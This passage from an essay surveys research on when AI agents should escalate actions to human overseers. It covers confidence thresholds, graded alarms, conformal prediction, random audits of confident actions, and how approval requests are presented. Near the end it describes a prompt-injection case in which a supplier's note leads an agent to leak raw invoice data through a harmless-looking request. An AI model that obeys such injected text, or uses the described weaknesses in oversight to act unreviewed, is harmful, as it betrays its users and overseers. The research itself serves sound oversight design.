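Likelihood alarms use a similar idea. They have several levels that indicate how probable a real problem is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one in 1988 with only four participants, in an experiment that Colcombe describes. Participants did an easy or hard tracking task while an automated monitor helped them with a second, diagnostic task. The monitor used either an on-off alarm or a likelihood alarm with four states: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". When tracking was hard, participants did better on the diagnostic task with the likelihood alarm, and their tracking was no worse.

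The clearest support for the idea comes from an experiment in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005). Thirty students did flight-like tasks while a separate screen warned of engine faults. To respond to an alarm, they had to leave their main task and call up the engine readings, much as an overseer has to stop working to review a request. Each half-hour session had 18 true alarms and 82 false ones. An on-off system made all 100 look and sound alike. A graded system split them into 16 "danger" alarms, 14 of them true, and 84 "warning" alarms, four of them true.

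With the on-off system, students responded to 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones, so they were practically choosing at random. With the graded system, they responded to fewer alarms in total, but to 80% of the true ones and only 27% of the false ones. Bustamante and Bliss had told the students how reliable each level was. The levels were also very good at separating true alarms from false ones, and an agent's confidence reports may be much worse at this.

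In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey found a similar shift in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had to repair faulty containers while placing orders. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that participants acted on about 70% of on-off alarms, which were true 43% of the time. With graded alerts, they acted on 99% of top-level alerts, which were true 88% of the time, and 31% of lower-level alerts, which were true 29% of the time. Graded alerts led to fewer wrong decisions only when participants couldn't open the raw data to check an alert. When they could, people with either system made equally few wrong decisions, but those with graded alerts got more of their other work done. People can often check approval requests too, so adding a probability may do more to save overseers time than to prevent errors.

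Wiczorek and colleagues then compared an on-off alarm with graded systems in an experiment with 44 students. Both graded systems reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced missed faults. When alerts had three levels, participants acted on only one of the 34 lowest-level alerts, although 18% of those were true.

That was sensible in the experiment, where a missed fault and a needless repair lost the same number of points. It would be bad policy for the database, where a missed error loses eighty times as much time as a review takes. An alert that is 18% likely to be true corresponds to an agent that is 82% confident, and someone who approved such requests without reviewing them would lose an average of more than seven hours on each deletion.

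Other experiments found no benefit, or harm:

- Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested 24 student pilots in two experiments on aircraft conflicts. Adding a "maybe" level brought no general benefit, and in one experiment the pilots' tracking got worse. About half of the "maybe" alerts were real conflicts, roughly the same share as among all the aircraft, so that level told pilots almost nothing.
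- Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage over on-off alarms when they made checking more costly.
- Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students look for forbidden items in baggage. When the automated aid was 90% reliable, students with graded advice had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.87, below the 2.56 of the aid alone, while those with on-off advice did better than the aid. There were only six students at each level of reliability.

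These experiments support showing graded certainty when the grades are informative and people can't easily check for themselves. They give less reason to expect that it will help people catch more errors, which matters most when an error would do serious harm. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) found that people missed the fewest faults with an on-off alarm that had a stricter threshold, although the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems. People may take an alarm more seriously when it is rarely false.

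### Numbers, words and ranges

An agent could express its certainty as a number, a word or a range. A number is the easiest to score and to multiply by the stakes, but "94%" looks precise even if the agent would have answered 88% to a slightly different question.

Words are quicker to read than numbers and don't suggest precision that isn't there, but different people may interpret the same word differently. In the chemical-plant experiment with three levels of alert, "probably too high" was true only half the time. An overseer can't tell whether "very likely" is above or below the 98.75% at which reviewing the deletion stops being worthwhile. Words work better when each has a published range, such as 90% to 97% for "likely", and somebody checks that the actual frequency falls within it.

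A range can describe a quantity or a probability. Comparing all the records would show whether "between 0 and 250 of these records are wrong" was true. "The chance that this deletion is right is between 80% and 99%" is harder to check, because the deletion will turn out to be either right or wrong. If the overseer has to decide immediately, only the average of that probability range affects the expected loss. But if there is time to investigate, a wide range can indicate that a little more evidence would change the estimate a lot.

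### The deletion request, rewritten

Under this view, the agent would label each probability, put the one about harm first, and explain where its figures come from. With the invented numbers used above, the request might read:

Suppose an agent asks a person to approve permanently deleting 4,120 customer records that match another record on name and address. The agent estimates a 94% chance that all 4,120 are true duplicates, based on 200 earlier deletion requests with similar figures, of which 187 were correct. It also estimates a 3% chance that the deletion causes about 40 hours of repair work, a 60% chance that the person would want the records deleted rather than archived, and an 80% chance that the migration succeeds if the person approves. The main risk to the migration is old date formats, which the deletion does not affect.

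The first line of figures gives an expected loss of 1.2 hours, so half an hour of review is still worthwhile. The overseer can settle the question behind the 60% without investigating, by telling the agent to archive the records. "94% likely to be correct" alone would not have prompted either decision.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives a different list of what a review request should contain: the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the action's impact, and the agent's past actions. It does not include a confidence score. A request could contain everything on both lists, but it would take longer to read, and the overseer's time was the reason for adding a number.

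## The case for asking only when uncertain

An agent could use a probability to decide whether to send a request at all, instead of printing the probability on every request. The overseer would get fewer requests and have more time to examine each one.

### Abstaining at a price

Statisticians worked out the basic rule long before anyone built AI agents. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow, in which a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed price. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs c. If the classifier has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so it should

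answer if p > 1 − c, and otherwise abstain.

If c is 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule works without the exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. An agent that only decides whether to ask therefore just needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. This is an advantage over giving a probability with every request, because an overseer who multiplies the chance of error by the stakes needs that probability to be accurate.

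Researchers call this method selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a pair of functions, one that gives an answer and one that decides whether to use it. Coverage and selective risk measure how well the pair works. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For an agent, coverage is the share of actions it takes without asking, and selective risk is the error rate among those actions.

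Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The agent in the earlier example had 150 confident requests, three of them wrong, and 50 doubtful ones, seven of them wrong. If it acts alone on all 200, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 5%, but if it acts alone only on the 150 confident ones, coverage falls to 75% and risk to 2%. An agent that reports 95% confidence in every action has a flat curve, because any 150 actions it picked would be wrong about 5% of the time.

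The curve depends only on how the confidence reports rank the actions, so it measures discrimination but not calibration. Researchers still use it to judge language models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies scientific reasoning, reports the area under the curve, for which lower values are better, and the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage.

### Asking someone who knows better

A threshold on the agent's confidence doesn't account for whether the overseer knows any better. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the old database writes dates with the day first, and the overseer, who built that database, would know for certain. The agent is only 70% sure whether two records with similar names belong to one person, but the overseer would be guessing from the same records and would do no better. With a threshold of 80%, the agent asks only about the names, when it should ask only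 about the dates.

In learning to defer, researchers train a system to choose between its own answer and a person's, so it has to learn the person's strengths as well as its own weaknesses. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) cites Madras et al. (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples. For approval requests, the method would need records of how often the overseer was right about each kind of action. Most companies probably don't have these records, and an overseer may also become less likely to catch mistakes over the course of a day.

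### A robot with two bowls

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to use it for planning with language models. Their system, KnowNo, uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do.

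In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. If only one option scores above a cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several do, the robot shows the person those options and asks which one they meant.

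The cut-off comes from a calibration set, a few hundred scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. For each scenario, the method computes

score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct option),

so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit. With 400 scenarios and a permitted failure rate of 15%, the method takes the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.9, every option with at least 10% confidence goes into the set. A robot that gave the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 35% would ask. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off slightly more strictly than this, to allow for an unlucky calibration set.

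The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model ranks the options badly, the sets get bigger and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options in the list. The system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

In a test with a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked for help often, at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method that added up the model's confidence scores needed help at 72% of steps to do about as well.

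The guarantee holds on average across scenarios like those used for calibration. A robot could therefore meet an 85% target even if it nearly always failed on rare instructions, as long as it nearly always succeeded on common ones, and the permitted failures might include the metal bowl. Ren and colleagues also assume that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set, that the text given to the model fully describes the scene, that the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and that the person always answers correctly. They leave human error to future work.

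The assumption of similar scenarios is hard to meet for an agent that migrates a particular database once. A low permitted failure rate also makes the cut-off depend heavily on a few calibration scenarios. If the rate were 1.25% instead of 15%, the cut-off would be the 396th lowest of 400 scores, with only four scenarios above it.

When KnowNo asks a person to choose between two bowls, the person can't simply click "approve" out of habit. Other approval requests could also require a choice.

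### The price of a question

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply Chow's reasoning to agents that can hand a decision to a person. Let r be the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong action, in the same unit. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If it asks, the cost is r. The agent should therefore ask when r < (1 − p) × w, which is the same as

p < 1 − r/w.

For the database deletion, a review takes half an hour and an error takes 40 hours to fix, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.5/40, or 98.75%. For a folder rename that takes an hour to undo, a half-hour review would give a threshold of 50%. An agent that used 90% for both would delete records too readily and ask needlessly about folders. The threshold therefore has to vary with the action, but the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a single threshold, τ.

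DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. For example, an agent that overstates its confidence by three percentage points would rate a deletion with a 96% chance of being right at 99%, and so would act without asking. It would save half an hour of review but incur an expected loss of 1.6 hours.

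### When the overseer misses errors

In this derivation, a review costs r and nothing else, so the overseer must catch every error. Suppose instead that the overseer has a catch rate of h. If the agent asks, the expected cost is now

r + (1 − p) × (1 − h) × w,

because some wrong actions go ahead anyway. Asking is worthwhile only if

r < (1 − p) × h × w, or equivalently p < 1 − r/(h × w).

If the deletion has a 95% chance of being right, a review by a perfect overseer saves 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours on average. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the review saves only 0.27 hours, less than the half hour it takes. The confidence above which the agent should act without asking falls from 98.75% to about 91%, so the agent should act without asking more often when the overseer is worse.

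That conclusion is too simple, because the testers did not spend half an hour on each command. Careless review misses more errors but takes less time. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about the deletion is worthwhile if the overseer spends less than about 16 minutes on it, and a glance takes a few seconds. But a glance still leaves an expected loss of 1.73 hours, whereas a careful review that finds the error takes half an hour in total.

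The number of requests matters because it affects which kind of review people do. Suppose all 200 requests are deletions like this one, a careful review takes half an hour and catches every error, and a glance takes no time and catches 13.6%:

| Policy | Review time (hours) | Errors carried out | Total loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 10 | 400 |
| Ask about all 200, careful review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
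| Ask about all 200, glance | 0 | 8.6 | 346 |
| Ask about the 50 doubtful ones, careful review | 25 | 3 | 145 |
| Ask about the 50 doubtful ones, glance | 0 | 9.0 | 362 |

Carefully reviewing everything gives the smallest loss. It also follows from the threshold, since even the agent's confident reports, at 98%, are below 98.75%. However, it takes two and a half working weeks, and few people would keep it up. If they would end up glancing at all 200, it is much better to ask about only 50 and have people examine those properly.

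If the overseer still only glances at each request, asking less catches slightly fewer errors, because nobody looks at the other 150 actions. An overseer who spends half an hour on each of the 50 must catch at least 28% of the errors in them for asking less to beat glancing at all 200. The case for asking only when uncertain therefore depends on people reading more carefully when they get fewer requests. Research on alert fatigue and rare targets makes that plausible but does not show how much the catch rate would rise.

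Wrongful refusals add to the time lost by asking. If an overseer refuses one sound deletion in ten and each wrongful refusal wastes an hour, the average request wastes almost six more minutes.

### Where language models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models ask at sensible points. They had eight models, two from each of four families, predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person.

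Most prompts included a hint about how reliable the prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers used these hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the line fitted to its choices, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if the hint made the prediction certain.

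Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Since these prompts did not mention costs, none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company could greatly change its overseers' workload by replacing one model with another, even if it kept the same instructions.

The researchers then removed the hint. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it now escalated with how often it had escalated at known levels of accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's average inferred estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions were as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

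Overconfidence and reluctance to ask did not go together. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still escalated very readily when given the hint. Anyone deploying an agent therefore needs to measure both its confidence and its threshold for asking.

To see whether instructions would help, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The figures are the shares of decisions to act or escalate that matched that threshold:

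| Model | Hint only | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost and compare it with the cost of asking. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including all of those about films, which were not in its training data.

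However, it had learned only the arithmetic and had not learned to judge its own reliability. Without the hint about how often it was right, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. That share fell to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as a question, which put the threshold for asking close to the invented figures. An agent about to delete customer records rarely has such a hint. Getting better at weighing errors against questions will not help agents much if they can't foresee their own failures.

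### Checks during a long task

Uncertainty also builds up across steps. An agent with a 93% chance of getting each step right has only a 31% chance of getting sixteen in a row right, so it might never be uncertain enough about any single step to ask, even though it will probably fail at the whole task.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, the participants usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

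The researchers' model assumes that once a step goes wrong, all later ones are wrong too. For each point where the next check could happen, it adds up the expected time needed to confirm the result, find the first error, correct it and redo the work. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total time. Frequent checks waste time if the agent is reliable, but they reduce searching and redoing if it is unreliable.

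In a study with 48 participants, this schedule reduced average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, compared with a single check at the end. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Each check was 38% faster, since people had fewer steps to think about.

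The study used a simulated agent whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance, so it did not test whether real agents could supply the numbers. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with benchmark results and updating them as the agent succeeds or fails. Six of the seven tasks that each participant did contained an error, which gave people good reason to look carefully. The model also considers only time and assumes that any step can be redone. It would need a much larger penalty for a permanent deletion.

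### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent can escalate to another model as well as to a person. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model operates a computer and hands the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when failure seems likely.

LEASH never asks the small model how confident it is. The researchers first run it on a set of practice tasks and record its hidden states, the internal activations it produces as it reads the task and acts. They label these states according to whether the work succeeded. During a new task, LEASH calculates

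uncertainty = (distance to past successes)² − (distance to past failures)²,

with a measure of distance that allows for how widely the recorded states are spread. A high value means that the current state looks more like the failures. LEASH checks this once before the task starts and again after every action. It sets its thresholds to hand over a chosen share of tasks, so the score only has to rank tasks and does not have to be a probability.

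On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 37.4% of tasks alone. With LEASH, which handed 64.1% of tasks to Opus 5, success rose to 73.7%. That is about the same as using Opus 5 for everything (72.9%), at 19% less cost per task. Handing over nearly the same share at random gave 61.7%. Across four small models, LEASH beat random handovers by 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points.

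The uncertainty score is only partly responsible for the system's success. After a handover, the small model continues to monitor the large one and can make it reconsider an action. Without this monitoring, success with the Qwen model was 67.9%. The score was only moderately good at predicting failure. In the two models for which Wang and colleagues compared methods, its AUROC after each action was about 0.58 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

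Encouragingly, a weak signal can still help decide which tasks to hand over. But a person, unlike Opus 5, might get tired of receiving them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their score estimates how likely the small model is to fail, not how much the large model would help. If both would fail, the handover is wasted. Learning to defer tries to solve this problem.

### A second radiologist for risky scans

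The largest test of letting software decide how much human attention a case gets comes from breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the top tenth.

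The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group but found more cancers (338, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000). The rate of false positives was not significantly higher in the AI group.

Finding more cancers at screening could still leave dangerous ones undetected, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing AI support was not meaningfully worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast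 cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

These results support giving risky cases more attention, but we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from deciding who read which scans. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 and above, and radiologists could see the risk scores. Every scan also had at least one human reader, so the comparable policy for agents would be for people to give every request a quick look and the risky ones a thorough review, rather than let confident actions through unseen.

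The risk score also differs from an agent's doubt about itself, because it estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, not how likely the software or the radiologist is to be mistaken. An obvious tumour gets a high score even when nobody doubts it. A similar score for agents would estimate the danger of an action from its features, such as how many records it deletes and whether a backup exists. Permanently deleting 4,120 records would get a high score even if the agent was sure they were duplicates. The mammography software's developers had also trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That software was separate from the people whose work it allocated, whereas an agent that decides when to ask is judging its own work.

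### Errors that the agent is sure about

The main objection to asking only when uncertain is that people never get to review the agent's confident errors. In the earlier example, three of the ten errors are among the 150 actions with 98% confidence. These may be the hardest to find later, because nobody has a reason to look for them.

Risk scores have the same weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the Swedish trial's software on past Norwegian mammograms. The version used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave it to more of those found by screening, 93.5%, but to no more of the interval cancers, 44.5%. Under the trial's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one radiologist read their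 scan. A second reader would not have found all of these cancers, because many were probably not visible at the time. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers at the previous screening.

One answer is to keep fixed approval rules for serious or irreversible actions, as many systems do. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Under the threshold formula, if a wrong deletion wasted 4,000 hours instead of 40, an agent should act alone only when it was more than 99.9875% sure. To be 95% certain that the agent's error rate at that confidence level was low enough, someone would have to check about 24,000 such actions and find no mistakes. Almost nobody could do this, so it is safer to ask every time.

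The list of such actions has to be short. A rule that covers every deletion, even of temporary files, would bring back the routine requests that the threshold was supposed to stop.

Random audits can cover what the rules leave out. The agent would send the overseer a random sample of the actions it was confident about, as though it had doubts. If it sent 15 of the 150, the overseer would spend another seven and a half hours on review and would find an error in about one batch in four. Each review would still be worthwhile, because a deletion with a 2% chance of error has an expected loss of 0.8 hours, which is more than the half hour the review takes.

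The greater benefit of audits is that they measure how often confident actions are wrong, which the agent's own reports can't establish. After about 240 audits without an error, the developer could be 95% sure that the error rate was below 1.25%, the limit for letting the agent delete records without asking. If the audits showed a higher error rate, the developer could raise the threshold or stop relying on it.

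Audits should probably look like any other request, because an overseer who knew that the agent was confident would be tempted to glance and approve. Mixing in 15 audits would reduce the share of wrong requests from 14% to about 11%, which is still more than twice the share among all 200 actions. But audits are reliable only if the overseer reviews them carefully. If the overseer caught just 13.6% of errors, an audit of actions that were wrong 2% of the time would show an error rate of about 0.3%, and the agent would appear safe to leave unsupervised.

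## The case for stating what is unknown

Even when an agent asks at the right time, the overseer needs to know what to check. An overseer told that a database deletion is "94% likely to be correct" knows that something might be wrong, but not where to look. They could compare dates of birth, search for a newer backup, or find out whether anybody wanted the records deleted. Some researchers therefore want the request to state the specific doubt, what would happen if it is justified, and what evidence would settle it.

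### Something to check

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) gave an early version of the argument in *Position*. They want systems built on language models to explain which possibilities compete, why the system is uncertain between them, and what could reduce the uncertainty. They would use numbers only between programs, where one program compares another's confidence with a threshold, because people may trust a high number blindly.

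People who check an agent's work often check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants tested an agent's work and looked through its results, but never gathered the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An overseer of the deletion could make the same mistake by opening thirty pairs of records and confirming that the names and addresses match, which the agent had already found. If the request listed dates of birth as the missing evidence, the overseer would check those instead.

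Naming the doubt can also make review much quicker. Suppose the deletion has a 6% chance of being wrong, and four of those six percentage points come from relatives who share a name and address. A query that compares dates of birth would find them in three minutes, a tenth of the time a full review takes, and would save an average of 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 hours. If the agent has permission to run the query, it should do so before it asks anyone. The request then needs to list only the doubts the agent couldn't settle itself.

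### Four kinds of doubt

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, divide an agent's total uncertainty about a task into parts:

U(task) = U(request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ)].

The sum runs over the steps of the task. Actionᵢ is what the agent does at step i, and observationᵢ is what a tool or a person sends back. U is a measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more possibilities. The total doesn't show which part is large. Even the uncertainty of one action is ambiguous, because it may be high either when the agent doesn't know what to do or when several actions would work equally well.

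For an approval request, it is more useful to sort doubts by what would settle them:

| Doubt about | Example from the database deletion | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | The user may want the duplicates archived | An answer from the user |
| The state of the world | Matching records may belong to relatives, and last night's backup may exist | A comparison of dates of birth, and a question to the database administrator |
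| The action's effects | Deleting a customer may also delete that customer's orders | A trial run on a copy of the database |
| The agent's own competence | The agent may be bad at matching records | Its results on similar jobs, or a check by somebody else |

An overseer who is also the user can usually settle the first kind of doubt by answering a question. But Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users may not know the missing information either. For example, the manager who ordered the migration may not know whether the accounts department needs the old records.

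Doubts about the world or an action's effects call for more information, which thinking harder about the request won't supply. Somebody has to run the query, phone the administrator or try the deletion on a copy of the data. An overseer who can do none of these should refuse or postpone the action, however convincing the request is.

An agent's doubt about its own competence is the hardest kind for an overseer to act on. A warning like "This match may contain mistakes" is true of any match, and the agent would have to judge its method with the same abilities that are in question. The overseer needs evidence from outside the agent, or a different person or system to do the job.

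The older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible, is less helpful here. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that it breaks down once a system can ask questions. An agent given a vague instruction can't reduce its uncertainty by itself, but asking the user one question may remove it. Researchers have tried showing uncertainty for single tokens, relations and whole outputs, but an overseer mainly needs to know which doubts somebody could settle.

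### Separating a vague request from a hard task

An agent with a single confidence score may report 50% because the task is difficult or because the instruction is vague. It should ask the user a question only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers at every step:

- Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its chosen action will help to complete the task, as the agent understands it.
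- Request uncertainty is 0 if the instruction settles everything that matters, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice about which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.

If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. The method uses only prompt instructions, so it works with commercial models whose internals are closed.

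Matsnev tested the method on simulated online shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the instructions. An agent might have to buy a shirt without knowing the colour, or put a mug "somewhere". If it asked about an incomplete instruction, it received the full one. Agents using the two comparison methods could also ask, but they reported only one confidence score. One of these methods kept past scores and explanations in the agent's memory.

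The results below are averages over five language models. F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that concerned incomplete instructions, with recall, the share of incomplete instructions that the agent asked about. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1, household tasks | F1, shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One confidence score, kept in memory | 0.50 | 0.21 |
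| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.46 |

It clearly helped to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the comparison methods were poor. Half of the instructions were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. Matsnev's method barely beat that F1 score on household tasks and did much worse on shopping tasks. Its decisions about whether to ask were right about 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% of the time on shopping tasks, the latter being about the level of chance.

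The results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GLM-4.7, the method made the right decision on 72% of shopping tasks. With GPT-5.1, it asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping instructions, although 94% of its questions on household tasks were justified.

Estimating a second number may also distract an agent from its work. Average task success across all benchmarks and models was 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with Matsnev's method. That difference could be partly due to chance, but Matsnev found that agents that failed tended to spend much of their reasoning debating whether the instruction was complete and little of it on the action.

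### Doubts that disappear between steps

An agent can state a doubt only if the information it has when it writes the request still includes that doubt. Suppose an early step of the migration finds that 3,873 pairs of records match on name, address and date of birth, and that another 247 pairs lack a date of birth. The later step that writes the request receives only a list of 4,120 record numbers headed "duplicates".

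*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision becomes a list, search query or command that later steps rely on because it is complete and well formed. The output can be the same whether the choice was easy or nearly a tie. Later steps can estimate the risk again, but they can't recover the alternatives that the earlier step considered.

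Passing a confidence score along with the list would help somewhat. But Shi and colleagues argue that a score doesn't show what to do next, since an agent should ask a question when the instruction is ambiguous and search again when the search results are weak.

In November 2026, the same group published a method for keeping the alternatives. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have one step pass the next a set of candidate answers. Each comes with a weight and with part of the model's hidden state. The weights add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises them. In simplified form,

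new weightᵢ ∝ old weightᵢ × exp(changeᵢ),

where changeᵢ is positive if the evidence favours candidate i and negative if it counts against it. The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

For one pair of customer records, the candidates might be "same person" at 0.9 and "two people" at 0.1. If the agent then finds two different dates of birth, the change for "same person" might be −3, which divides its weight by about 20. After rescaling, the weights are 0.31 for "same person" and 0.69 for "two people". If the earlier step had passed on only "same person", the agent would have had no second candidate to switch to.

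The experiments tested two small language models on four question sets, which covered yes-or-no questions, mathematics and questions that need several facts. The first stage received private evidence and passed its result to a second stage, which received new evidence but not the private evidence. In all eight combinations of model and question set, LProp gave better answers than four other methods of tracking uncertainty and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85.

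LProp's gains in accuracy varied by task. With the model Qwen3-8B, it answered 83.1% of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 78.7% for the next best method, but in mathematics it led by only 89.5% to 89.2%. It also processed 61% less text than a method that keeps written explanations of its confidence. In another test with the same model, it corrected more inherited errors than versions that passed on only probabilities or a short written summary.

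LProp needs access to a model's hidden states, which most companies don't provide for their best models. Shi and colleagues also tested it on questions with known answers, not on actions such as deleting files. People can't read hidden states, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when a person has to inspect the result. That summary could list the candidates and their weights. For the customer database, an extra column marking the 247 pairs without a date of birth would preserve the most important doubt.

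### Four ways to show the same request

The overseer can also lose track of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request is harmful only because of what an earlier step put in the file.

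The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests:

- A conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- An exact-action prompt adds the tool's precise inputs.
- A chronological log adds the user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contains the same facts as the log but reorganises them. It quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined consequence in one place, with links to the steps that support it. In the example, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

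Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each interface. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
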